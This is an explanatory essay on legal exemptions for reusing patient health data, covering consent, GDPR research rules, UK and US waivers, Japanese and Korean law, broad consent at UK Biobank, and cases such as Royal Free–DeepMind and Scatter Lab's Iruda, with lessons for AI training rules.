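# Legal exemptions for reusing health data, and their lessons for AI training rules

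## What an exemption for reusing health data does

Secondary use of health data means using patient records for a purpose other than the one a hospital or doctor collected them for. For example, a researcher might count a diagnosis in a study years after a doctor recorded it to treat the patient. Many countries impose legal duties on such reuse, above all a duty to ask the patient, but lift some of these duties for research and a few other purposes. A rule that lifts a duty for a named kind of use is an exemption. In 2026 Japan and South Korea enacted exemptions for training AI, and the EU is negotiating its own.

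Suppose a hospital group wants to use the records of one million past patients to train a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home. A company will build the model and sell it to other hospitals. Projects like this are ordinary. In *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records*, Havranek, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built such models from 200,799 stays in eight hospitals. Several of them work for Hirslanden, a Swiss hospital group. The number and cost of readmissions help explain the demand. Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*, put the number of 30-day readmissions in the United States at 3.8 million in 2018, at a cost of $58 billion. Older statistical models predict readmissions poorly, often scoring 0.63 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is no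 better than chance and 1 is perfect, according to *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions*, a 2025 review.

### The duties in the way

Four duties stand between the hospital group and its model: medical confidentiality, consent, purpose limitation and the special protection of sensitive data.

Confidentiality is the oldest of these duties. In *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) trace it to the Hippocratic Oath and say it matters in practice because patients tell their doctors less when they cannot count on secrecy. Roughly one in six patients report avoiding care, treating themselves, giving false information or taking similar steps to protect their privacy. In the readmission project, the duty becomes a constraint when the records reach the company's engineers, who have no part in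 anyone's care.

The other three duties come from data protection law, which is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the EU and a national version of it in the UK. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and silence does not count (EUR-Lex). Nobody told the million patients about a predictive model when they came in with a broken hip, so the group has no consent to rely on.

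Purpose limitation bars an organisation from reusing personal data in a way that is incompatible with the original purpose. To judge compatibility, the organisation must weigh the link between the two purposes, its relationship with the people concerned, the nature of the data, the likely consequences for them and the safeguards in place. If the data was collected for treatment, using it to predict readmission is closer to the original purpose than using it to sell a product. But the GDPR treats scientific research under proper safeguards as compatible from the start, so whether a project counts as research matters a great deal.

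The GDPR has a stricter rule for sensitive ("special category") data, which includes health and genetic data. It prohibits using this data unless a listed exception applies. One exception covers care and the management of health services, which is why a hospital can keep records without a consent form. Another is explicit consent. A third covers scientific research, but only on the basis of EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. Member states may also add their own conditions for health data, so the same project can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

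When an exemption lifts one of these duties, the others still apply. The GDPR's preamble states that further use should not conflict with a binding duty of secrecy, so a research exemption in data protection law does not by itself release a doctor from confidentiality. The hospital group must still keep the data secure and use no more of it than the project needs.

### One record in three versions

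The group could try to avoid the problem by changing the data. Here is a fictional patient's record, first as the hospital holds it and then in the three forms the law distinguishes.

| | Original | Pseudonymised | De-identified (US list) | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Ruth Adler | Code 7F3K92 | Removed | Removed |
| Born | 14 March 1951 | 14 March 1951 | 1951 | 1950s |
| Sex | Female | Female | Female | Female |
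| Postcode | 60614 | 60614 | 606 | Removed |
| Admitted | 3 May 2023 | 3 May 2023 | 2023 | 2020–2024 |
| Diagnosis | Heart failure | Heart failure | Heart failure | Heart disease |
| Readmitted | 21 May 2023 | 21 May 2023 | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |

In pseudonymised data, a code replaces the name, and the hospital keeps the list that connects the two. The GDPR's preamble classes such data as personal because someone with the list can undo the coding. According to Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU*, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on 4 September 2025 changed the accepted classification. Someone without the list could still identify Ruth Adler by matching the birth date, sex and postcode in her record to those on a voter roll. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) cites an estimate that the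 combination of those three facts is unique for more than half of US residents.

One of the two ways to de-identify data under the American privacy rule is to remove a fixed list of 18 types of identifier, including names, full dates and most of the postcode. The hospital must also not actually know of a way to identify someone from what is left. Year of birth, sex and a three-digit postcode can remain, but together they single out only about 0.04% of US residents. Once these conditions are met, the rule stops restricting the data, although HHS describes the remaining risk as very small but "not zero".

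The GDPR has no such recipe. Data is anonymised only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, and singling someone out counts as identifying them. The record in the table's last column would probably count as anonymous if thousands of other women had an identical one, but probably not if the diagnosis were a disease with forty known cases. Anonymity therefore depends on the whole dataset and on what other people know, so nobody can judge it from a single record. Anonymising data also removes information. A readmission model may well need the exact dates missing from the last two columns.

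Training a model means running the records through it repeatedly and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions match the known outcomes most of the time. When training ends, the company has a file of those numbers and could delete every record. But the file is not automatically anonymous. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, warns that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, a problem known as memorisation.

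### The devices that countries use

Legislators can allow reuse in several ways. A research exemption lets researchers use records without consent if they meet conditions set by law. Broad consent is a single agreement to a range of unspecified future projects. Removing identities turns the records into one of the altered forms above, so some or all of the duties no longer apply. Under an opt-out, the hospital uses a patient's data unless the patient objects. A trusted research environment is a secure computer system where approved researchers analyse records that they cannot take away. An access body is a public authority or committee that decides who may use the data, and for what.

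Countries combine these approaches. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch code of conduct that requires consent by default. The code waives consent if asking would burden the patient too much, the group is too large for the care provider to ask, or the answers would be too few or too selective to correct for. Even then, the research must serve the public interest, researchers must protect the data, for instance by pseudonymising it, and patients must not have objected. The code therefore combines a research exemption with an opt-out and partial removal of identities. A group of a million patients would plausibly meet the size condition, but it is harder to say whether a commercial product serves the public interest.

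The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation, relies more on institutions. National access bodies will issue permits, and users will work in secure environments and may not re-identify anyone, according to the explainer *European Health Data Space (EHDS)*. A law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*, lists training and testing algorithms on anonymised or pseudonymised data among the permitted purposes. The rules apply in stages from 2027 to 2035, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025).

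### The case for reuse without consent

Researchers cannot always ask every patient for consent. *Ethical aspects of sudden cardiac arrest research using observational data*, a 2018 review, notes that most people who have a sudden cardiac arrest die of it and others lose the capacity to decide. A study limited to patients who could consent would leave out those who fared worst. The research ethics guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences let an ethics committee waive consent if the research would not be practicable otherwise, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk.

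People who reply to consent requests also differ from people who do not. The cleanest evidence comes from a South Australian trial that de Man and colleagues include in their review. Researchers who wanted to link children's vaccination records to hospital records randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to an opt-in or an opt-out procedure. When mothers had to opt in, 21% took part; when they had to opt out, 4.4% did so, leaving 95.6% in. Most of that gap came from mothers who did not reply. Under the opt-in procedure, mothers with a university education were about three times as likely to consent as those with the least schooling, while under the opt-out procedure education made no significant difference.

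Illness can affect whose data is missing under a consent requirement as much as schooling does. In a New Zealand breast cancer register that asked for consent, 13% of the patients without consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who consented. A gap like that would be serious for the readmission model, which is supposed to flag the sickest patients. The register's data do not, however, separate patients who refused from any who never received the form.

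*A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures* (2016) concludes that statisticians cannot correct for the gap, because the direction of the bias differs from study to study. Others have argued that the bias is usually small and can be adjusted for. Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that its size cannot be known, since nobody observes the outcomes of the people who declined. That reply seems right, but it also gives no reason to assume that the bias is always large.

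Asking patients for consent also costs money and reduces the number included. *Ethical issues in implementation research*, a 2008 paper, cites a Canadian disease register that spent a quarter of its budget on consent and reached 50.6% participation. Registrations at the Hamburg Cancer Registry fell by 70% after a consent requirement was introduced, and registry research stopped.

Consent does not always go this badly. Across the 13 studies in the Dutch review that used only an opt-in, 84% of people agreed, with a range from 18.6% to 99%. Rates varied widely with how researchers asked, averaging 56.5% for requests by post and about 90% for requests at registration or intake. The argument for an exemption is therefore stronger for old records, where a letter is often the only way to reach people, than for records that hospitals have yet to collect.

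Porsdam Mann and colleagues also make a moral argument that does not depend on bias. If someone can prevent a great harm with very little sacrifice, they ought to do it, as when a passer-by can save a drowning child by wading into a shallow pond. Thieves can already steal medical records from hospitals, so contributing those records to well-secured research adds little risk. They conclude that patients have a duty to contribute, and that ethics committees should by default allow minimal-risk studies without consent. They would allow riskier studies without consent only if obtaining it is impossible or impracticable, the benefit very significantly outweighs the risk, the public knows about the research, and anyone harmed receives compensation.

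### The case against

The main objection to an exemption is that people lose control of what they told a doctor. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) answers the argument that sharing records is like rescuing a child from a pond. A passer-by can see that the child is drowning and that wading in will help, but a patient cannot tell whether a given study will prevent any harm, since it may find nothing or its findings may never reach a clinic. Donating blood or money may well do more good, so there is no reason to single out sharing records as a duty.

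Ploug also describes harms that the pond argument leaves out. Between 12% and 15% of patients already withhold information from health staff because of privacy worries, which harms their own treatment and degrades the records researchers want. Research can also stigmatise a group without any leak, for example by publishing how much more obese patients cost the health system. Neither point quite supports a consent requirement. The figures on withholding measure worry about health records in general, so we can't tell from them how much a research exemption would add. And if enough patients agreed to a study of obesity costs, it would also stigmatise those who refused.

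The argument about control is stronger. Ploug argues that people should choose the purpose their health data is used for, even though states don't ask each citizen to approve each use of their taxes. Money is impersonal and goes into a common pot, while a health record describes one person and is used directly for one purpose. A former patient of the hospital group might gladly help medical research but object to a company selling the result. An exemption with no opt-out gives that patient no chance to make the distinction.

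The little evidence in these sources on public attitudes fits that reading. *Let's get the best quality research we can* (2013) describes British discussion groups in which every participant would have agreed to a review of their records if asked. They split equally on whether the records could be used without asking. Some thought the public benefit was enough to justify it, and others thought it was simply courteous to ask.

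Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues (2022), in *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, take a position between the two camps. They reviewed 42 articles and found "impractical" used in four senses: asking demands too much of researchers, ruins the results, harms the patient or means nothing to the patient. They accept that asking is impractical when patients are untraceable or would be hurt by it, but they argue that hardship for researchers does not excuse them from building a system in which people can be asked. On that view, the hospital group might have a case for waiving consent for those of its million past patients it can no longer trace, but a much weaker one for future patients.

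## Research exemptions and who may use them

A research exemption would spare the hospital group from tracing a million past patients and asking their permission, but only if building the readmission model counts as research. In the EU, the group makes that judgement itself and has to defend it if a regulator asks. In England and the United States, a committee normally has to agree before identifiable records reach the company. Japan's exemption also depends on the kind of institution doing the work.

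### The route through the GDPR

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, reusing personal data for research is presumed compatible with the original purpose only if the project meets the safeguards in Article 89. A research group that meets them can skip the usual comparison of old and new purposes. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft that the board adopted in April, confirm this but add that the group must still check that its use of the data is lawful.

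Reusing health data for research requires a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. A hospital can often rely on the basis it used to collect the records. A company that receives the records and decides what to do with them needs its own basis, most likely "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh its interest against those of the patients. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) would give genuine research significant weight in that assessment, even when it is done for profit.

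Health data needs a further permission, and getting it is the hardest step. The research exception for sensitive data, Article 9(2)(j), applies only if a separate EU or national law covers the project. Without such a law, the group has to ask for explicit consent.

National research exemptions differ a great deal. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows research on sensitive data without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the patient's. Ireland's Health Research Regulations of 2018 require explicit consent by default, with an exception for some low-risk chart reviews by a hospital's own staff. Otherwise, a national committee can lift the requirement only if the public interest in the research significantly outweighs the public interest in requiring consent. The BioMed Alliance (2026), a group of medical research societies, points out that countries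 may also set stricter rules for genetic data and biobanks, and it wants guidance written specifically for health research. The EDPB's draft does not provide this guidance because it omits national research law and the specific rules on health data, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026).

Article 89 sets the conditions for all these permissions. Researchers must use no more data than they need, and must work with anonymised data if that is enough for the purpose. If it isn't, they should use pseudonymised data. The EDPB accepts directly identifying data only where it is strictly necessary for the research. Depending on the risk, the board also expects safeguards such as ethical oversight, secure processing environments and confidentiality agreements.

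In return, researchers may limit some of the patients' rights. The GDPR itself does this for three of them:

- Researchers who got the data from someone else need not inform each person if that would take disproportionate effort.
- They may refuse to erase data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.
- They may reject an objection if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

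National law may also restrict people's rights to see their data, correct it, and limit or object to its use, again only where exercising those rights would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. This test is strict enough that the group would struggle to refuse a single request for erasure made before training, because removing one patient from a million would hardly affect a readmission model. It would have a better argument if thousands of the sickest patients asked at once.

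### Committees that lift the duty to ask

None of this affects medical confidentiality, which in England is a separate duty under common law. Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 lets the health secretary make regulations that set that duty aside for medical purposes, including research. Under those regulations, the Health Research Authority decides on research applications and the health secretary decides on the rest. Both take advice from the Confidentiality Advisory Group, whose members include doctors, researchers and lay people.

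An applicant must show that the project serves a medical purpose and is in the public interest, and that neither seeking consent nor using anonymised data is practicable, given the cost and the available technology. Research also needs a favourable opinion from an ethics committee, and approvals are reviewed every year. Approval allows a hospital to release the records but doesn't require it to, and data protection law still applies in full.

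The power does not cover uses that are mainly about deciding the treatment of particular patients. For those uses, doctors rely on the patient's implied consent to share information among the people providing care. Developers of software that will later guide treatment therefore need different legal routes at different stages of the product's life.

American law has two waivers. The first comes from the Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects people in federally funded research. An ethics board may waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without identifiable data, and would not harm the rights and welfare of the people concerned. Where appropriate, researchers should inform people afterwards.

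The second waiver comes from the health privacy rule, HIPAA, which requires a signed authorisation before a hospital uses or discloses records for research. An ethics board or a special privacy board can waive this requirement. The board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal, based on a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible and a written promise not to reuse the data. Since a revision that took effect in 2018, the Common Rule has exempted much record research that HIPAA already regulates, so a hospital often needs only the HIPAA waiver.

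Both American rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. The definition does not depend on who carries out the work, so the company building the readmission model could qualify. But the hospital may charge only a cost-based fee for records it discloses for research without the patients' authorisation. If a hospital builds such a model for itself, HIPAA lets it use its own records for quality improvement without a waiver, as long as generalisable knowledge is not the main aim. A hospital that plans to publish its findings can therefore face more review than one that does not.

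Japan's research exemption depends first on who is doing the research. The Act on the Protection of Personal Information relaxes several consent rules for academic research by universities and similar bodies, unless the use would unjustly harm someone's rights. University hospitals already fell under this exception, but ordinary hospitals, whose main business is treatment, generally did not. The 2026 amendments explicitly extend it to hospitals and clinics, according to *Navigating Japan's proposed APPI amendments*, Tanaka and Wachi's analysis of the bill before it passed. In Japan the hospital group could now use the exception to study readmissions itself. The company could not use it for its product and would have to see whether it qualified for the separate new exemption for statistics and some AI development.

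### What counts as scientific research

The GDPR does not define scientific research. A recital, a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation, calls for a broad reading that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. This lack of a definition is common in EU law. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* traces special treatment for research back to a 1992 directive on rental and lending rights and finds few formal definitions of it since.

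The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a definition of scientific research to the UK GDPR. It covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded and whether or not it is commercial. The House of Lords voted to require that the research be in the public interest, but the government removed that requirement in the Commons, and in the final Act it applies only to public health studies. A company using a recognised method to improve a readmission model would have a good claim to be doing research under this definition.

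The EDPB takes a narrower view and uses six factors to decide what counts as research. Researchers should work methodically, follow the ethical standards of their field, produce results that others can check, and be qualified and free from undue pressure. The work should also aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and have the potential to add to science or apply existing knowledge in new ways. An organisation can presume that a project is research if it meets all six factors. If it misses some, the project may still qualify, but the organisation has to show why.

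Commercial work can pass this test. In one of the board's examples, a fictional AI start-up and a university study bias in generative models, with ethical review and outside funding. They publish a peer-reviewed paper, and the company may still use the results commercially. In another example, a retailer's marketing staff analyse sales data to plan a campaign. This fails the test because they share nothing, have no independent review and pursue only the company's interests.

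The readmission project lies between the two. If qualified researchers design the study, an ethics committee reviews it and the company publishes how well the model works, the project looks much like the start-up. The company could keep its trade secrets, because the board accepts legitimate limits on what researchers share. The fourth retraining of the model, done by the product team at a customer's request, seems less likely to meet the factors on independence and contribution to knowledge.

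EU legislators may soon define scientific research in the GDPR itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), research would have to contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim at society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It could also support innovation and further a commercial interest.

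Member state governments, acting through the Council of the EU, deleted the definition of research in their first draft. In April 2026 they restored it in a stricter form that drew on the EDPB's guidelines (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). The new version added the principles of autonomy and independence, a systematic method, transparency and verifiable results. A June draft, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), keeps these principles in its preamble. It states that companies may carry out research and use the results commercially, and it leaves each organisation to justify, case by case, why its work counts as research.

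| | UK Act of 2025 | EDPB draft | Commission proposal | Council of the EU, June draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial research can qualify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethical standards | Not mentioned | Factor | Required | Factor |
| Aim of benefiting society | Public health studies only | Factor | Required | Expected |
| Independent researchers | Not mentioned | Factor | Not mentioned | Expected |
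| Results that others can check | Not mentioned | Factor | Not mentioned | Factor |

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany objected to the lack of an impact assessment, among other things. Negotiations begin once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February.

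Wyber reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators have proposed opposing definitions of research. Aura Salla, of the centre-right, follows the OECD's template for research and development. Marina Kaljurand, of the centre-left, drops the sentence on commercial interests and confines research to autonomous work in the public interest. Some amendments would state that developing, training and testing AI can be research, while others, from the far left and the far right, would exclude these activities.

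The Omnibus contains a separate exemption for sensitive data in AI training, but the Council of the EU limits it to data that ends up in a training set incidentally. A company that sets out to train on patient records can't use it and would still need consent, the research exemption or another existing exception.

Civil society groups object to having a new definition at all. *Assessment of the first draft*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, welcomes the deletion that the governments later reversed. EDRi argues that several relaxations of the GDPR, including those on purpose limitation, storage and transparency, depend on the word "research", so a wider definition would widen them all, and extra safeguards would not change who qualifies. It expects companies to present commercial reuse of data, including AI development, as research.

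EDRi describes a real mechanism but overstates how much the current law keeps companies out. The GDPR's preamble already counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific research, and the start-up in the EDPB's fictional example qualifies without any amendment. The Commission's wording omits independence and checkable results, the two conditions an ordinary product team would find hardest to meet. The June draft largely addresses that objection, at least on paper.

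Research funders would rather have a good definition of research than none. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in November 2026, Science Europe welcomes the progress in the Council's negotiating position but asks legislators to define research by the nature of the activity and its methods, not by its expected contribution to innovation. A definition based on innovation could exclude basic research, exploratory work and attempts to reproduce earlier results. For example, a team that repeats a published readmission study to check its findings is doing science, but it does not apply knowledge in a novel way. Wyber, who writes from the perspective of researchers, universities and libraries, adds that deleting the definition would leave regulators and courts to decide case by case what counts as research, so researchers would still face the uncertainty they face now.

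### Two products at the boundary

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began sending identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results and involved no machine learning, so the case concerns developing a medical product rather than training a model.

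The trust justified the project legally as direct care. It argued that Streams would help doctors treat patients, so patients had given implied consent, just as they do when a doctor shares a blood result with a specialist. The trust did not present the project as research or seek section 251 approval for it.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, rejected the argument from implied consent in July 2017. When the trust transferred the records, DeepMind was using them to test whether the app was clinically safe, and nobody was yet using it to treat patients. The regulator was not persuaded that a safety test needed 1.6 million records. It also found that the trust had told patients too little, and that someone who had visited the emergency department years earlier would not have expected a technology company to receive their record to test an app. The National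 Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, had already reached the same view on implied consent.

The regulator imposed no fine, and the trust could keep using Streams. The trust signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would respect confidentiality, assess the effect on privacy, and commission an independent audit.

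The Korean case involved messages as private as health records. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, ran two apps that analysed users' conversations on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, and told them how their partner felt about them. It then used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users to develop Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman. Its replies came from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. Scatter Lab launched Iruda in December 2020 and withdrew it about three weeks later.

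Scatter Lab argued that users had consented to the training by logging in to the two apps, which meant accepting privacy policies that listed the development of new services among the uses of the data. In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission held that this was not enough, because people who wanted relationship advice could not have foreseen that their messages would train a chatbot. The company had therefore gone beyond the purpose for which it collected the messages. It had also failed to remove names, phone numbers and addresses from them before training.

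The commission also considered 1,431 sentences that Scatter Lab had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Korean law allows the use of pseudonymised data for scientific research without consent, but anyone who passes such data on must leave out information that could identify a person. The posted sentences still contained names and places. For these and other violations, including collecting data from children under 14 without their parents' consent, Scatter Lab had to pay 103.3 million won, or about $93,000.

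A rule based only on the type of institution would have allowed the Royal Free's use of data, because it is a hospital, and blocked Scatter Lab's, although both used data in ways the people concerned did not expect. A rule based on purpose can cover both cases, and it can be applied again each time the same data is put to a new use. EDRi argues that training an AI system should not count as a separate purpose from the system's eventual use. Applied to Streams, that principle would have helped the Royal Free, because the eventual use was care. The regulator protected patients by treating the test as a separate purpose.

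The weakness of a purpose-based exemption is that the organisation that wants the data also describes the purpose. "Direct care" and "new services" were both broad enough to cover almost anything, and regulators examined them only after records had been transferred, about 20 months after the first transfer in the Royal Free's case. Section 251 and the American waivers require that examination before the transfer. Under the GDPR, whether anyone checks beforehand depends on national law. So if the hospital group's first study qualifies as research and the company later wants new records to retrain the model for its customers, the company may well decide for itself whether the exemption still applies.

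## Broad consent to future research

The hospital group could ask future patients for permission at admission instead of relying on a research exemption. But it does not know which models it or the company will want to build ten years from now. The usual solution is broad consent, which leaves future projects unspecified.

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data and samples from half a million volunteers, recruited them with broad consent between 2006 and 2010. By signing its *Consent Form* (2006), they gave access to their medical records "for health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)". Under the terms in its *Information Leaflet* (2010), they could not accept some types of research and refuse others. Approved users could include researchers abroad and companies looking for new treatments.

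After people consent, others decide which researchers can use their data. Researchers apply to UK Biobank, which checks their credentials and refers difficult applications to a committee. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* therefore describes broad consent as consent to governance more than to research. On that view, changing the governance changes what people agreed to. The leaflet promised monitoring by an independent Ethics and Governance Council, but an in-house advisory committee has since replaced it, according to *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025).

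UK Biobank volunteers can withdraw at three levels. They can stop all contact, stop both contact and the flow of new records, or end all further use of their data. Even at the third level, UK Biobank cannot remove their data from completed analyses. Our Future Health, a newer British study, sets a similar limit in *How can I leave the programme?* According to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, the company that runs its research platform has enforced withdrawals since April 2026 by blocking certain files until researchers update them. The procedure has no step for a model already trained on those files.

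### Four legal versions

The GDPR requires consent to be specific, which broad consent by design is not. Recital 33 eases the conflict by accepting consent to "certain areas of scientific research", but a recital only guides interpretation. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent, regulators should interpret this recital more strictly for sensitive data. The UK's 2025 Act goes further by including broad consent in the definition of consent. Researchers can rely on it only if they cannot fully identify their purposes when they ask for consent, and if asking in this way meets recognised ethical standards.

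| | GDPR, Recital 33 | UK Act of 2025 | US Common Rule | German form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guide to interpretation | Part of the definition of consent | Optional route to an exemption | National template |
| Scope | Certain areas of research | An area of research | Types of research a reasonable person would expect | Medical research |
| Partial consent | Where the purpose allows | Where the purpose allows | Not required | Separate choices for records, insurance data, samples and contact |
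| Time limit | None | None | Stated on the form, can be indefinite | New data for 5 years, use for 30 |

The German form, the most detailed of the four, comes from the Medical Informatics Initiative, a network of university hospitals. The country's data protection authorities accepted it in 2020. Patients can sign up for emails about new studies, so they can withdraw before a study they dislike begins.

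The American option has been available since January 2019. If a patient agrees, later research on identifiable records can proceed with only a limited ethics review. But if a patient declines, the ethics board can never waive consent for that patient's data, as *Understanding Broad Consent* points out. Hospitals that ask every patient must therefore record each refusal and check it before each future study, while those that ask nobody can still apply for a waiver, or remove the identifiers and avoid the rule altogether. Unsurprisingly, few institutions have adopted this option. *Broad-scale informed consent*, a 2019 survey of American research centres, found that adoption of broad consent policies in general was patchy, and that a notable number of centres planned to reuse only de-identified samples.

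How many people agree depends heavily on what they have to do. UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people to a visit lasting two to three hours, and the 5.5% who took part were healthier than the national average. Signing a form at hospital admission takes much less effort, and most people agreed to such requests in the review by de Man and colleagues. The subject of the research matters too. In *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research*, only 15% of respondents would donate cells under broad consent once they knew the cells might be used to grow small models of brain tissue. Another 36% would refuse, and 37% said it depended.

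### Uses that people did not expect

From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. Members understood that the study was about diabetes, but the form they signed covered the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. A member learned of this work at a doctoral presentation in 2003, and the tribe sued. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood.

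No court decided whether the form covered the later studies. Read literally, it might well have covered the schizophrenia study. A more carefully drafted form would have helped the university in court, but it would not have changed what the members thought they were agreeing to.

Texas did not ask parents for consent. Hospitals there take a few drops of blood from newborns to test for inherited disorders, and from 2002 the state kept the leftover blood spots indefinitely and gave some to researchers. Five parents sued in 2009. The state settled and destroyed more than five million spots, so researchers lost the whole collection, including samples from families who would have agreed. Journalists then discovered that the state had also given several hundred spots to a military laboratory for a forensic DNA database.

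Both settlements depended on the samples still being available to return or destroy. If researchers had already trained a model on data from the samples, neither remedy would have affected the model.

UK Biobank has faced milder complaints of the same kind. Its leaflet promised volunteers that insurers would not receive any individual's information. Metcalf and Sadowski, in *Asserting the public interest in health data*, discuss reports that UK Biobank shared data with insurers developing AI systems to analyse risk. UK Biobank replies that such research is in the public interest and that de-identification protects volunteers. The promise can be read as covering only identifiable information, but a volunteer could reasonably have taken it to rule out sharing any data with insurers.

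Barn objects to the insurers' projects and to an indirect use of the data. UK Biobank approved research on genes and cognitive ability, and companies later used this kind of research to sell embryo screening for predicted intelligence. An access committee can refuse an insurer's application, but it has much less control over what others do with published findings.

### The dispute over GP records

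The volunteers' consent covered their GP records, but UK Biobank still struggled to get them because a patient's consent allows a practice to release a record without requiring it to. In England, each practice controls its own records and is legally accountable for sharing them, as Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*.

UK Biobank's *Obstacles to obtaining coded primary care data* describes its attempts to get participants' coded data from GP practices. In 2017 it obtained data through TPP, one of the two main suppliers of GP software, after giving practices the chance to opt out, which only one did. A committee of doctors' representatives recommended asking each of the other supplier's practices to agree. UK Biobank tried this with 600 practices and then with 100, sending copies of the signed consent forms and offering to cover costs, but no more than 20% agreed either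 time. During the pandemic, it obtained data from every practice for COVID-19 research under a government notice. After the notice expired in 2022, about 10% of practices agreed in another pilot with 100 practices.

Much like the mothers in the South Australian vaccination trial, few of these doctors objected and few replied. "Withholding" is therefore a slightly unfair word for what most practices did. In The Times' *Watershed moment as doctors' records linked to UK Biobank*, Naomi Allen, UK Biobank's chief scientist, blamed legal liability and busy doctors.

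In February 2026 the health secretary took this decision away from GP practices. NHS England had collected GP data for COVID-19 purposes, and it must now share that data with approved studies for wider health research (Gray, 2026, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*). The studies can receive records only for participants who gave explicit consent, or who lack capacity to consent and can lawfully be included in research. NHS England audited how UK Biobank and two other studies had obtained consent, and a group that included the National Data Guardian and the British Medical Association (BMA) was satisfied with the result.

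The government argues that some diagnoses appear only in GP records and that practices lack the resources to assess each request. UK Biobank adds that GP data would roughly double the number of depression and dementia cases it can identify. It also argues that the volunteers' consent still holds, because fewer than 0.1% raised concerns when it told them about an earlier request to their GPs. That is weak evidence, since people who never read the message would not have complained.

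The BMA does not oppose sharing with consent, but its representative David Wrigley objected that the government had collected the data on "pandemic-only promises" and that GPs could not refuse the new use. He also called for patients to be better informed, because the volunteers had consented so long ago (Pulse, *GP patient data to be made available for research*). The campaign group medConfidential goes further in its *Process note on the GPES Data for Consented Research Direction* (2026), arguing that the direction affects every patient who has not opted out and that nobody will believe such promises in the next emergency.

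medConfidential is wrong that politicians may now use the records however they like, because the direction limits sharing to approved studies and their participants. Its complaint about the promise is stronger. Practices must formally provide the whole pandemic dataset for the new purpose, including records of people who never joined a study. The volunteers got what they had signed up for, but the government broke a promise to everyone else to deliver it.

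Oddly, the direction still excludes volunteers who have told their GP not to share data beyond their care, even if they also gave UK Biobank explicit consent. For now, researchers are not receiving the other volunteers' new GP data either. After de-identified records appeared for sale online, UK Biobank promised to withhold the new data until it had improved its security, according to Pulse's *No new GP data to be shared by Biobank until security improved* (June 2026).

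### Consent given before generative AI

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers. Given a person's past diagnoses and the age at which each occurred, Delphi-2M estimates which of more than 1,000 diseases they will get next, and when. It is adapted from GPT-2, an early language model, and handles diagnoses as if they were words. On the same scale as the readmission models, where 0.5 is chance, it averages 0.76, falling to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead, and it predicts diabetes less well than a single blood test does.

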